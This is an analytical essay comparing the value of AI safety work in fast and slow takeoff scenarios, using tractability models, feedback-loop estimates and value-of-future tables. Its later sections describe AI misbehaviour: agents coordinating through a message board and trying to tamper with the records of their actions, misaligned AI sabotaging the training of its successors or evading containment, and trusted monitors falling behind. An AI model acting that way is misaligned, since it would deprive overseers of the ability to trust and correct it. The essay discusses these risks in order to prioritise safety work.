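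More money also makes some kinds of people scarcer. Training fellowships are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 new researchers in 2026, but there are too few experienced researchers to supervise them. Only a few dozen people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. An extra grantmaker or research manager may therefore be worth more now than when the field was smaller, even though an extra dollar is worth less.

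Independent scrutiny of AI companies may stay neglected for a different reason. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns against Anthropic's conduct, argues that researchers avoid criticising the company for fear of losing money or jobs. It overstates the case by calling Anthropic's leadership roughly the field's only funder, since more than half of the money on Manifund's list for 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. But the concern will become more serious if Anthropic's founders keep their pledges to donate.

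Some failures have no test, because they are too new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Automated researchers cannot work on these, and in a slow takeoff they are also the failures companies are most likely to leave alone, as Shlegeris warned. In a fast takeoff, the most neglected work will be anything that needs months of calendar time, because there will not be enough time to do it after takeoff begins.

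## Whether safety work achieves more in one scenario

Most of the comparisons so far assume that a given percentage increase in work achieves as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. Cotton-Barratt explained why in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). His reasoning applies to problems that only need to be solved once and have no similar problems to compare them with, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture or building an economical fusion reactor.

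### Why a percentage increase might be worth the same in both

In Cotton-Barratt's model, a problem is solved completely once the work on it reaches some threshold, and any less work achieves nothing. Nobody knows where the threshold is. He suggests testing how uncertain people are by asking whether they would give more than a 30 percent chance to any tenfold range of difficulty, such as 1,000 to 10,000 person-years. If they wouldn't, they are unsure even of the order of magnitude.

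On a logarithmic scale, such a person's probabilities form a broad, smooth curve. Cotton-Barratt approximates it with a flat box, in which every tenfold range between two limits is equally likely. He admits that this is crude, but in his example the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two in the middle of the range. If x is the least work that could plausibly solve the problem and y is the most, the chance that z units will solve it is:

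chance of success = log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

For example, alignment might take anything from 10 to 1,000,000 person-years. That range covers five factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in work adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. A fast takeoff that receives 1,000 person-years of work has a 40 percent chance of success, and a slow one that receives 100,000 has an 80 percent chance. Raising either total by 1 percent adds about 0.09 points, so tractability is the same in both.

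Accounting for past failure changes the estimates but doesn't favor either scenario. If people have already done 500 person-years of work without success, the box starts at 500, and a 1 percent increase adds 0.13 points in both scenarios. The possibility that alignment is impossible doesn't affect the comparison either, provided it is equally likely in both. Cotton-Barratt told a reader that the value of working on a problem is the value the work would have if the problem were certainly solvable, multiplied by the chance that the problem is solvable.

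Failure may also be better evidence about the approach than about the problem. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who cannot tell whether an idea was bad or the problem is hard. The researcher's best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and going back to old ones. A slow takeoff would leave more time for this.

Another way to represent ignorance makes a fast takeoff more tractable. Cotton-Barratt starts with a Pareto distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. Under it, the chance that a problem remains unsolved falls as a power of the work done. If the power is 0.3, a 1 percent increase in work achieves about four times as much at 1,000 person-years as at 100,000. But Cotton-Barratt sees no obvious way to work out the right power from first principles. The distribution also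 implies that a solution could come at any minute, which people may have good reason to doubt.

Alignment may also be several problems rather than one. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt shows that returns for a whole field are roughly logarithmic if the difficulties of its problems span several orders of magnitude and harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Suppose ten problems need 10 person-years each, ten need 100 and ten need 1,000. Each group takes ten times as much work as the one before but brings the same benefit. The result also requires that no single problem is worth far more than the rest, so it would not apply if one unsolved problem were enough to cause a catastrophe.

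Some evidence supports this pattern. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, though he grants that other causes may contribute. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young fields.

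AI safety is a young field, which is a reason to take the square-root figures in the earlier break-even table seriously. If progress follows the square root of total work, a 1 percent increase in work achieves ten times as much in a takeoff that receives a hundred times the work. Slow takeoff would then be the more tractable scenario, although the field might mature before the takeoff ended. The number of first-rate contributors is also a doubtful measure of progress.

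### When extra work achieves almost nothing

In an online debate about AI safety careers, one participant suggested that people may be "just screwed" if timelines are short, and that somewhat longer timelines may be more tractable. Applied to fast takeoff, this is the earlier objection that too little work may be done to get past the flat start of an S-shaped curve.

We can test this by replacing the flat box with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 100,000 person-years. The chance of success then follows an S-shaped curve as work increases. A fast takeoff again receives 1,000 person-years and is near the flat bottom of the curve, while a slow takeoff receives 100,000 and is on the steepest part, with a 50 percent chance of success. The table shows how the comparison changes with people's confidence about the difficulty, measured by the probability they give to the most likely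 tenfold range, about 32,000 to 320,000 person-years.

| Probability of likeliest tenfold range | Chance of success, fast | Points from 1% more work, fast | Points from 1% more work, slow | Value of an extra person-year, slow ÷ fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 55% | 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 68% | 0.003% | 0.0001 | 0.34 | 30 |

At the limit of Cotton-Barratt's test, a slow takeoff is about three times as tractable as a fast one. But it receives a hundred times as much work, so an extra person-year still does about 30 times as much good in the fast takeoff. An extra person-year does equal good in both only when people put a 55 percent probability on the most likely tenfold range. At 68 percent, working on fast takeoff is close to useless. These figures leave out the probability of each takeoff, and including it would favour slow takeoff more if slow takeoff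 is more likely.

People who are less sure can still reach the pessimistic conclusion about fast takeoff, but only if they are also very pessimistic about slow takeoff. If they put 30 percent probability on the most likely tenfold range, an extra person-year is equally valuable in both scenarios when the curve is centred on about 75 million person-years. Slow takeoff then has only about a 1 percent chance of success.

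Overconfidence about how hard alignment is can make work on slow takeoff look more valuable than it is. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against assuming that a little more work will solve a problem because the best estimate of its difficulty is slightly more than the work already expected. If alignment takes exactly 100,000 person-years and the world will otherwise do 90,000, another 10,000 turns certain failure into success. But if it could take anything from 10 to 1,000,000 person-years, the same work raises the chance of success by only 0.9 percentage points. That may still be well worth doing, given the stakes.

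Pessimism about fast takeoff requires less knowledge if it rests on a single bottleneck, because it doesn't depend on how hard the rest of alignment is. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work. Nobody can succeed with fewer than 1,000 units, however easy the unknown part is. Similarly, if making AI safe requires six months of experiments on a kind of AI that exists only after takeoff begins, no number of researchers can do it in three weeks. But if people can do the slow part before takeoff, doing it early could make success in a fast takeoff possible.

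### Work that comes too early and work that takes many steps

Ord discusses how much work people should do in advance in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at existential risk*. His main reason for waiting is nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that another part of AI was more dangerous, that policy mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

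Other work is more valuable early. Ord names three kinds: finding out whether the field is heading in the wrong direction, gaining lasting skills or influence, and increasing the people or money available later. He thinks it quite plausible that improving direction or producing growth is worth ten times as much early as late. If both guesses are right, timing can change the relative value of two kinds of work by a factor of a hundred, which is as large as many of the differences between takeoff scenarios.

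Ord was writing about decades of preparation. Surveys at the time put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, and he recommended mostly improving direction, skills and growth for the next decade, then doing more specific research. That decade is over and his own forecasts have moved earlier, so the discount for nearsightedness should be smaller now than it was in 2014.

Takeoff speed also affects whether people can correct early mistakes. In a slow takeoff, researchers can replace early work that turns out to be wrong, but in a fast one they may have to use whatever they have, even though the AI may change just as much.

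Ord's opposing consideration is serial depth. If research has to be done one step at a time, people may need to start early. He felt least certain about this consideration. Examples from business seemed to involve delays of a couple of years at most, and he did not know how the benefit of starting early compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

The value of early safety work depends on how long takeoff lasts. If the research requires eight steps in sequence and each takes three months, the whole chain takes two years. If researchers finish five steps before takeoff, nine months of work remain. The early work then makes the difference between failure and success in takeoffs that last between nine months and two years. A three-month takeoff would require researchers to finish seven steps in advance, while a ten-year takeoff would leave time for all eight without any early work.

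An early start on serial research can therefore matter more in a two-year takeoff than in a very short or very long one, so the need for serial research is not always a reason to prefer one end of the range. If each step takes several years, as the participant in the earlier debate about "technical philosophy" feared, an early start would also matter in a ten-year takeoff.

### What would still apply

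The forum essay *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that a slow takeoff could change the world so much that present work on institutions and policy becomes irrelevant. AI far below superhuman level might replace a large share of intellectual workers, and mass unemployment has often led to unrest. Organisations founded now might not survive in a useful form. People who have thought about the underlying problems could still suggest solutions, so foundational work may stay useful for longer.

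Technical work could also become outdated. The essay compares the change during a slow takeoff with the shift from earlier kinds of AI to machine learning, which brought very different technical problems. A tool for examining today's neural networks would be little use if another kind of system replaced them during a fifteen-year takeoff. It could be very useful in a fast takeoff that started from today's networks, as long as the network did not redesign itself so much that the tool stopped working.

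Cotton-Barratt suggests preparing for AI that arrives soon by making assumptions about what form it will take, so that people have solutions for at least some cases. With more time, he thinks a comprehensive approach might be preferable. The same trade-off applies to takeoff speed. Gambling on a solution that works for only one design is reasonable if takeoff is fast and nobody will have time to adapt it, but a slow takeoff gives people a chance to see which design they are dealing with first.

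Some useful engineering work may also be better left until later. *You should delay engineering heavy research* compares this work to a probe sent to Alpha Centauri, where one launched in 2040 could overtake one launched in 2025 because engines had improved. If AI makes programming much faster, a project that takes a year today could take a week later. In a slow takeoff, researchers can wait for this and still have years to use the result. In a fast takeoff, waiting is riskier because there might be only days between AI speeding up engineering and AI becoming uncontrollable, so a safety tool that has to be ready on the first day must be engineered in advance.

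### Research that AI could finish

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that long-term research can be valuable even if human researchers run out of time, because AI may finish it. Even a very incomplete line of research can help people tell future AI what to work on and judge whether it is making progress, so they rely less on the AI's own choice of direction. Nesov thinks this is especially true of theoretical subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations (the study of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason). Work on control or on interpreting language models is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

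Nesov writes about short timelines, but his argument depends mainly on takeoff speed. It requires a period when AI can do the research and people can still direct it and use the results. A slow takeoff provides this period. In a fast takeoff the period may be very short, so an outline that AI could follow from the first day could save a larger share of it, but only if checking the results doesn't take months.

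Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI will not pursue a line of research just because someone has started it. If companies decide what their AI works on, researchers with long-term ideas also need to convince company leaders that they are worth pursuing. Another commenter disagreed, because several companies have models of similar ability, and outside researchers can use any that remain publicly available. Others doubted that this would last, since companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research or stop offering their best models to the public. In a fast takeoff, a model three months behind the best one could be far less capable, so outsiders' access would matter less.

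Charbel-Raphaël accepted that a half-finished theory is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines make long-term theoretical research about ten times less useful. That research also takes time away from testing existing systems or working on policy. If the factor of ten is right, it is still the better choice under short timelines only if it would have been more than ten times as valuable as those alternatives had there been plenty of time. He also worried that a flawed theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction, and that theorists have an incentive to believe their work will remain relevant.

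The experiments with automated alignment researchers described earlier give Nesov's argument only limited support, since starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results. But those agents worked on failures they could measure, so they could find good methods by trial and error. Nesov's argument is about problems that have no test yet, where guidance could matter more. Bad work by a misaligned AI would also be hardest to notice on these problems. One critic of Nesov's post rejected the whole plan for this reason, arguing that the AI that people want to rely on would be untrustworthy.

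### Comparing alignment research, policy and field-building

Alignment research can help in both scenarios, but different projects suit each. A fast takeoff favours methods that are ready to use and keep working as AI becomes more capable. For short timelines, Forethought similarly recommends detailed plans that use existing techniques. In a slow takeoff, theory and methods for testing new kinds of AI should stay useful longer than fixes for particular models. Researchers will also have more chances to improve on early attempts.

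Policy work is more sensitive to speed because laws and treaties take time. In a three-week takeoff, almost the only useful rules are those already in force, such as a power to shut down a dangerous project, and they need a team that can use them within hours. However, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that a project that might start a fast takeoff could be easier to stop than one that takes many small steps, because it has a clear moment of danger. This depends on people knowing about the project and having good evidence of the danger. Before the first nuclear test, scientists investigated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and before CERN started its particle collider, they investigated whether it could destroy the world. Both projects went ahead after the investigations found no credible threat.

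A slow takeoff gives governments more time to act, but they may not use it well. People might come to treat AI like nuclear power and expect strict safety rules. According to the essay, it is more plausible that years without a catastrophe would make warnings seem alarmist, while growing dependence on AI would make it harder to stop. The AI safety community may also lose influence. Many of its members work at or with the leading AI companies, and Forethought expects this to help them less on long timelines, when governments or Chinese developers may be in charge. A long takeoff would leave time for the same changes. Policy work that trains officials or builds lasting political influence should survive these changes better than rules written for today's companies. Garfinkel's doubts about building strong enough institutions apply even with plenty of time.

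For field-building, the timeline usually matters more than takeoff speed. Forethought thinks that outreach to school and university students is much less valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027 than if it does by 2035 or 2045. Someone who starts training in 2027 cannot help much if a three-month takeoff begins in 2028, but could be an experienced researcher if it begins in 2040. Ord guessed that an hour of movement-building could produce a hundred extra hours of work later, until the people easiest to recruit have joined. This growth takes years, and it would stop when a fast takeoff began.

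In a slow takeoff, early recruits could train and manage newcomers, so field-building might continue to be useful for another decade. But since many newcomers would join anyway, recruiting people who can supervise them would be more useful than recruiting more beginners. Ord also warns that growing a movement too quickly can change its values or make it more likely to collapse, and a slow takeoff leaves more time for either to happen.

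Because of these differences, a single tractability score for fast or slow takeoff can badly mislead people. Suppose that 1 percent more alignment research adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success in either takeoff, while 1 percent more policy work adds 0.01 points in a fast takeoff and 0.15 in a slow one. Averaging the two kinds of work gives 0.055 points for fast takeoff and 0.125 for slow takeoff, so slow takeoff appears 2.3 times as tractable. That ratio is wrong for an alignment researcher, who achieves the same in both, and for a policy specialist, who achieves 15 times as much in a slow takeoff.

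Tractability estimates therefore apply to a particular kind of work in a particular scenario. Even "alignment research" may be too broad a category, since a tool for today's neural networks can be more tractable than a theory meant to outlast them in one takeoff and less tractable in the other. Someone who calls slow takeoff more tractable because governments will have time to act is rating policy, while someone who calls fast takeoff more tractable because research could solve its main problem is rating alignment research, so the two need not disagree.

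## How likely each takeoff is and what success would be worth

The formula for comparing scenarios also includes the probability of each takeoff and the value of succeeding in it. Current disagreement about these probabilities is largely about how much AI can speed up AI research. The value of success depends on how good the future would be if people avoided AI takeover.

### How AI research could speed itself up

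Most recent arguments for a fast takeoff start from a software feedback loop. AI improves the algorithms and code behind the next AI, companies put the new AI to work on research almost immediately, and it finds further improvements sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether this loop could compress years of progress into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Tom Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

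Extra researchers may not keep progress accelerating, because people find the easiest ideas first. Whether it accelerates depends on r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more AI researchers on the same chips. Progress then slows if r is below 1, stays steady if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

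Software would have to improve a great deal before progress became that fast. In a simple model where twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as quickly:

pace of progress = pace at full automation × A^(1 − 1/r)

Here A is software efficiency relative to its level at full automation. If r is 1.9, progress is ten times as fast once software is about 130 times as efficient. If r is 1.2, software has to become a million times as efficient for the same speedup. Someone who expects algorithms to reach a natural limit well before that should expect a smaller acceleration.

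The value of r is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The paper lists two estimates of efficiency growth that cover all of AI development, 3.5 times and 10 times a year. If research effort has tripled each year, r is 1.1 on the first estimate and 2.1 on the second. If effort has quadrupled each year, r is only 0.9 on the first estimate, and progress would slow after full automation.

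Even a high r would not guarantee a fast takeoff. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and a software-driven explosion appears impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues think we cannot yet tell from the data whether experiments have to grow this way. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, although developers can keep improving a model after its main training run.

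Acceleration could also stop partway. Suppose two steps in training each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that step to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and think uneven progress is likely to cause them. AI might also become far better than people at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at other valuable work. That would change AI research dramatically, but it would not be a takeoff in the sense of AI surpassing people in almost all areas.

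### The evidence from 2026

According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues report, AI completed 1 percent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in March and 26 percent in August. These figures don't measure how much faster the research is going. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require AI to do half of the work instantly. The speedup could be larger if AI also did useful work that nobody had time for, or smaller if people had to spend time checking its results.

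Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning progress would keep getting faster even without adding human researchers or computing power. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research and development at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to 2.4 times the original productivity and 15 percent to 4 times.

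By this estimate, a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, though the effect of each point has been growing. Two of the paper's co-authors discussed an earlier version in a note for METR (2026), which measures what AI can do. They called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Results from some direct tests have been less impressive. The Decoder describes METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 changes, and METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version from March 2026. They made only small contributions.

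This fits a common view that AI agents contribute to research but find only the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) set out to model this view in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. If this view is right, AI's share of the work could rise quickly while people still made most of the important discoveries. But a contest is a hard test when people have already found the easy improvements, and newer models may do better.

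In November 2026, after METR published a report from inside Anthropic, several forecasters moved their forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project titled its update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives a somewhat below 50 percent chance that AI becomes able to fully automate AI research in 2027, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Christiano, long the leading defender of gradual progress, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause.

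AI companies describe a similar acceleration, although they have commercial reasons to do so. According to *2027*, on therandomarchivist's personal blog, Google's chief executive said on an October earnings call that AI was already speeding up how the company trains and releases models, and that he expected further acceleration over the following year.

Most of these forecasts predict timelines, not takeoff speed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the full automation of coding and superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 and July 2034.

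These dates are a little over three years apart, which makes this a slow takeoff by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, though a short one. If AI can write all code before it reaches human level in other work, the takeoff would be even shorter. The November update moved the expected start much closer, but an early takeoff could still last several years.

Estimating the probability of fast takeoff therefore means combining several judgements. Someone who accepts all the evidence above might see a 60 percent chance that the software loop sustains itself after full automation. If it does, they might see a 50 percent chance that no bottleneck stops it before AI is far beyond human level, and then a 70 percent chance that governments and companies let it continue at full speed. Multiplying these gives 21 percent, which is above most of the break-even probabilities in the earlier tables. Someone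 else who accepts the same evidence might choose 30 percent for each judgement, which gives less than 3 percent and is below most of the break-even probabilities.

### Whether a faster takeoff is more dangerous

A fast takeoff would make it harder to use trusted weaker AI to control stronger AI, the safeguard Forethought mentioned earlier. Suppose a company needs six months to decide whether it can trust a model. Its best trusted monitor is then six months behind its newest model. If progress becomes ten times as fast, that gap equals five years of progress at today's pace, and the monitor may no longer be able to interpret what the new model is doing.

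People could also lose the ability to notice and fix problems as they do less of the research themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could sabotage the training of its successors or get around the measures meant to contain it. They cite the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of an AI getting around containment. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents tests to complete in isolation, but the agents coordinated through an improvised message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

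Speed is a particular problem when AI can accelerate attack more than defence. AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both work mostly with software, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

There are also reasons to think the difference in danger may be small. Automated researchers could speed up some safety work too. AI might also become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it does so in general, which would give people some warning even if the final stage was fast.

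Another reason is that today's AI may be unusually easy to align. It learns a lot about human values from human writing before developers train it to act on those values, unlike an AI trained from scratch to win strategy games. Forethought counts this in favour of short timelines, because an early superintelligence is more likely to resemble today's AI. This advantage would help in a fast takeoff only if AI kept the same basic design, and a year of progress at ten times the current pace could bring ten years' worth of changes in how developers build AI.

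A slow takeoff may also involve a larger number of dangerous steps. If each new generation of AI has a 1 percent chance of starting a takeover, ten generations carry a risk of about 10 percent and sixty carry about 45 percent. Smaller steps make takeoff safer overall only if they reduce the risk of each step by a larger factor than they increase the number of steps. They probably make each step safer, since engineers can more easily understand a system that differs only slightly from the last one. But years without a disaster could make people less careful.

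The danger of war may be greatest at intermediate speeds. Taylor suggests that in a very fast takeoff, one country might gain a decisive advantage before its rivals considered attacking, while a very slow takeoff would leave time for treaties. In between, rivals could see the advantage coming and attack to prevent it. A slower takeoff also means more years in which AI can help people make biological weapons before superintelligence provides good defences.

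Overall, a fast takeoff probably carries a higher risk of AI takeover, because so many plans for preventing a takeover depend on having time to respond. The arguments do not show how much higher the risk is, which matters because extra work achieves less in a scenario that is close to hopeless.

### How one actor could still dominate a slow takeoff

A fast takeoff can turn a small lead in time into a large lead in ability. If AI progress is ten times as fast as today, a project that is three months ahead has a lead worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace. If progress is twice as fast as today, a project needs to be 15 months ahead to have the same lead.

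Kokotajlo claims that a soft takeoff can still give one actor a decisive advantage. One way to read this is that a government or company could build up a 15-month lead over several years, especially if it kept its best models secret. Competitors might catch up if knowledge and AI models spread quickly.

MacAskill's estimates also imply a high chance of domination if takeoff is slower. He gives a 90 percent chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 75 percent if it happens by 2035 and 60 percent if it happens by 2045. These estimates are based on the date of automation rather than the speed of takeoff, but he and Taylor expect takeoff to be slower if automation happens later.

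If a country gained a decisive advantage, its courts, elections and divided government could still keep a few people from taking control. But AI could weaken these checks even in a slow takeoff, because leaders who automate soldiers and officials need fewer people to cooperate with them. The extra time in a slow takeoff would help only if people used it to strengthen the checks.

### What avoiding takeover would be worth

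MacAskill and Taylor separate two ways of improving the long-term future:

- Takeover impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if people avoid takeover
- Trajectory impact = improvement in that value × probability of avoiding takeover

Preventing takeover is worth less if the future would probably go badly even without one. Reducing the risk by 1 percentage point does twice as much good if the expected value of a future without takeover is 0.4 rather than 0.2.

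To estimate this value on different timelines, they assume that nearly all of it comes from the chance of a near-best future, and that such a future requires people to avoid four kinds of failure. They multiply the chances of avoiding each one. The table gives their estimates for full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, assuming no AI takeover. Each row also assumes success in the rows above it.

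| Chance of success | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
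| Avoiding failures of reflection or cooperation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published result | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product of the four rows | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Values are good enough if they would lead people to the right goals when those people reflected well. The last failure could happen if people made their values permanent too soon, or if groups with different values failed to make deals that would benefit them all.

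Most of the published results match the rows, but Taylor's figure for 2045 should be 0.157, not 0.14. MacAskill's differs by only 0.001, which may be rounding. After the corrections, the order for both is still 2035 best, then 2027, then 2045, but the gap between 2035 and 2045 is narrower. Forethought calculates that success is worth 58 to 93 percent more in 2035 than in 2045, whereas the rows give 62 to 75 percent.

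Taylor explains how the first row combines two risks. If AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, China has a 10 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, with a 50 percent risk of extreme concentration of power if it does. The United States has an 85 percent chance of gaining the advantage, with a 22 percent risk of a coup if it does. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24 percent, which leaves the 76 percent in the table.

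For 2045, Taylor raises China's chance to 50 percent and lowers the United States' chance to 35 percent, with only a 7 percent risk of a coup. The results for later dates therefore depend heavily on whether China overtakes the United States. If the two countries' chances stayed at their 2027 levels, the first row for 2045 would be about 89 percent instead of 75.

The advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes mainly from the less certain estimates. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main problem on short timelines, but moving from 2027 to 2035 improves the first row by only 5 percent for Taylor and 8 percent for MacAskill. The rows on values and reflection together improve by 25 percent for Taylor and 47 percent for MacAskill, though MacAskill's row on values partly reflects milder concentration of power, such as control by 100 people. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible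 guesses", and small changes to them can nearly remove the difference. Raising Taylor's 2027 estimates for these rows by 8 and 5 points, to match those for 2035, would give a result of 0.26 for 2027, almost the same as the 0.275 for 2035.

MacAskill and Taylor similarly warn that a slightly different model, or new estimates on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They originally expected later dates to be better because a world with short timelines seemed chaotic, but became much less sure after considering China's growing influence. They think the most important point is that the value of the future matters at all, rather than the numbers they assigned to it.

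Only some of this applies to takeoff speed. China's chance of leading depends on when AI arrives, so it gives no reason to prefer a fast takeoff in 2035 to a slow one starting the same year. The risk of a coup is more relevant, because Taylor expects a slower takeoff to give some protection. If a slow takeoff starting in 2027 reduced the American coup risk from 22 percent to the 10 percent in Taylor's 2035 scenario, and nothing else changed, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would rise from 76 to 86.5 percent. Success would then be worth about 13 percent more than in a fast takeoff. This probably overstates the effect of a slower takeoff, because Taylor also expects the world to be better prepared by 2035.

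A slow takeoff could also give people more time to think about their values before making permanent decisions, but it would give persuasive AI more time to corrupt those values. The calculation therefore weakly suggests that success is worth more in a slow takeoff, though the difference is too small to change the break-even probability much.

### How takeover risk changes the ranking of work

The probability of takeover can have a larger effect on which kind of work looks best. Suppose one project would remove a tenth of whatever takeover risk there is, and another would raise the value of a future without takeover from 0.20 to 0.22.

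If the risk of takeover is 10 percent, the first project reduces it by 1 percentage point and is worth 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. The second is worth 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018, or nine times as much. If the risk is 80 percent, the first project is worth 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.016, four times as much as the second, which is worth 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004. Someone who puts the risk at 80 percent in a fast takeoff and 10 percent in a slow one would therefore choose the first project to prepare for a fast takeoff and the second to prepare for a slow one.

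## Why the three factors cannot be scored separately

Many facts about takeoff, such as the risk of takeover, affect several factors at once. Multiplying separate scores for scale, tractability and neglectedness can therefore give a badly wrong answer even if each score is reasonable. Scores for fast and slow takeoff also leave out the benefit of changing which one happens.

### Counting the same fact more than once

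A single event can change all three scores. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident early in a slow takeoff. Governments ban the most dangerous designs, which lowers the risk and so reduces the problem's scale. Researchers learn what they need to fix, which makes the problem more tractable, and thousands of people join the field, which makes it less neglected.

All three factors should be revised, but each effect should count only once. Suppose a slow takeoff would have a 60 percent risk of AI takeover if nobody did any safety work. After the accident, total work rises tenfold, the newcomers bring the risk down to 30 percent, and tractability doubles. An extra unit of work is then worth 2 ÷ 10, or a fifth, as much as before. Also halving the score for scale, because only half of the risk is left, would give a tenth. This would count the newcomers' work twice, because dividing by ten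 already accounts for it. Halving the scale would be right if the ban, rather than the newcomers, had reduced the risk.

Counting one observation three times can also favour fast takeoff. Few people will have time to prepare for a fast takeoff, so it scores well on neglectedness. The same lack of preparation may then raise its score on scale, because the danger stays high, and on tractability, because nobody has tried the easiest solutions.

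80,000 Hours' ratios avoid this problem if people estimate them exactly as defined, but not if people go by the everyday meanings of "scale", "tractability" and "neglectedness". One remedy is to score each factor as if the others were equal, by asking how bad each takeoff would be if nobody tried to make it safe, and how far 10 percent more work would go if both had received the same amount. This is harder for takeoff than for most problems. Public reaction is a large part of what distinguishes a slow takeoff from a fast one, so it is difficult to picture a slow one in which nobody reacts.

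Scale and tractability also depend on how broadly the problem is defined. In a fast takeoff, the problem is usually keeping AI under control, while in a slow one it may also include unemployment, coups and wars. Suppose misalignment in a slow takeoff has a scale of 10, and someone adds political dangers with a scale of 90 that nobody yet knows how to reduce. Scale rises tenfold, while neglectedness barely changes because few people work on the added dangers. If the tractability score also stays the same, an extra alignment researcher appears to do ten times as much good for the same work. Tractability should fall to a tenth of its earlier score, because that work now solves a much smaller share of the larger problem.

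### Multiplying averages

Uncertainty causes a different error, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. In the earlier example, a scenario was equally likely to receive 10 or 1,000 units of work, and the average of one over the total was about 25 times one over the average total. Logarithmic scores, which 80,000 Hours has used, do not remove the problem. The midpoint between 10 and 1,000 units on a logarithmic scale is 100, and one over 100 is about a fifth of the correct average.

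The error changes direction if tractability rises with total work. In another invented example, other people are equally likely to do 1 unit of work or 100. If they do 1 unit, tractability is 0.1 because nobody has built the tools that make extra work productive. If they do 100, tractability is 1. The table shows three ways to estimate the value of an extra unit.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
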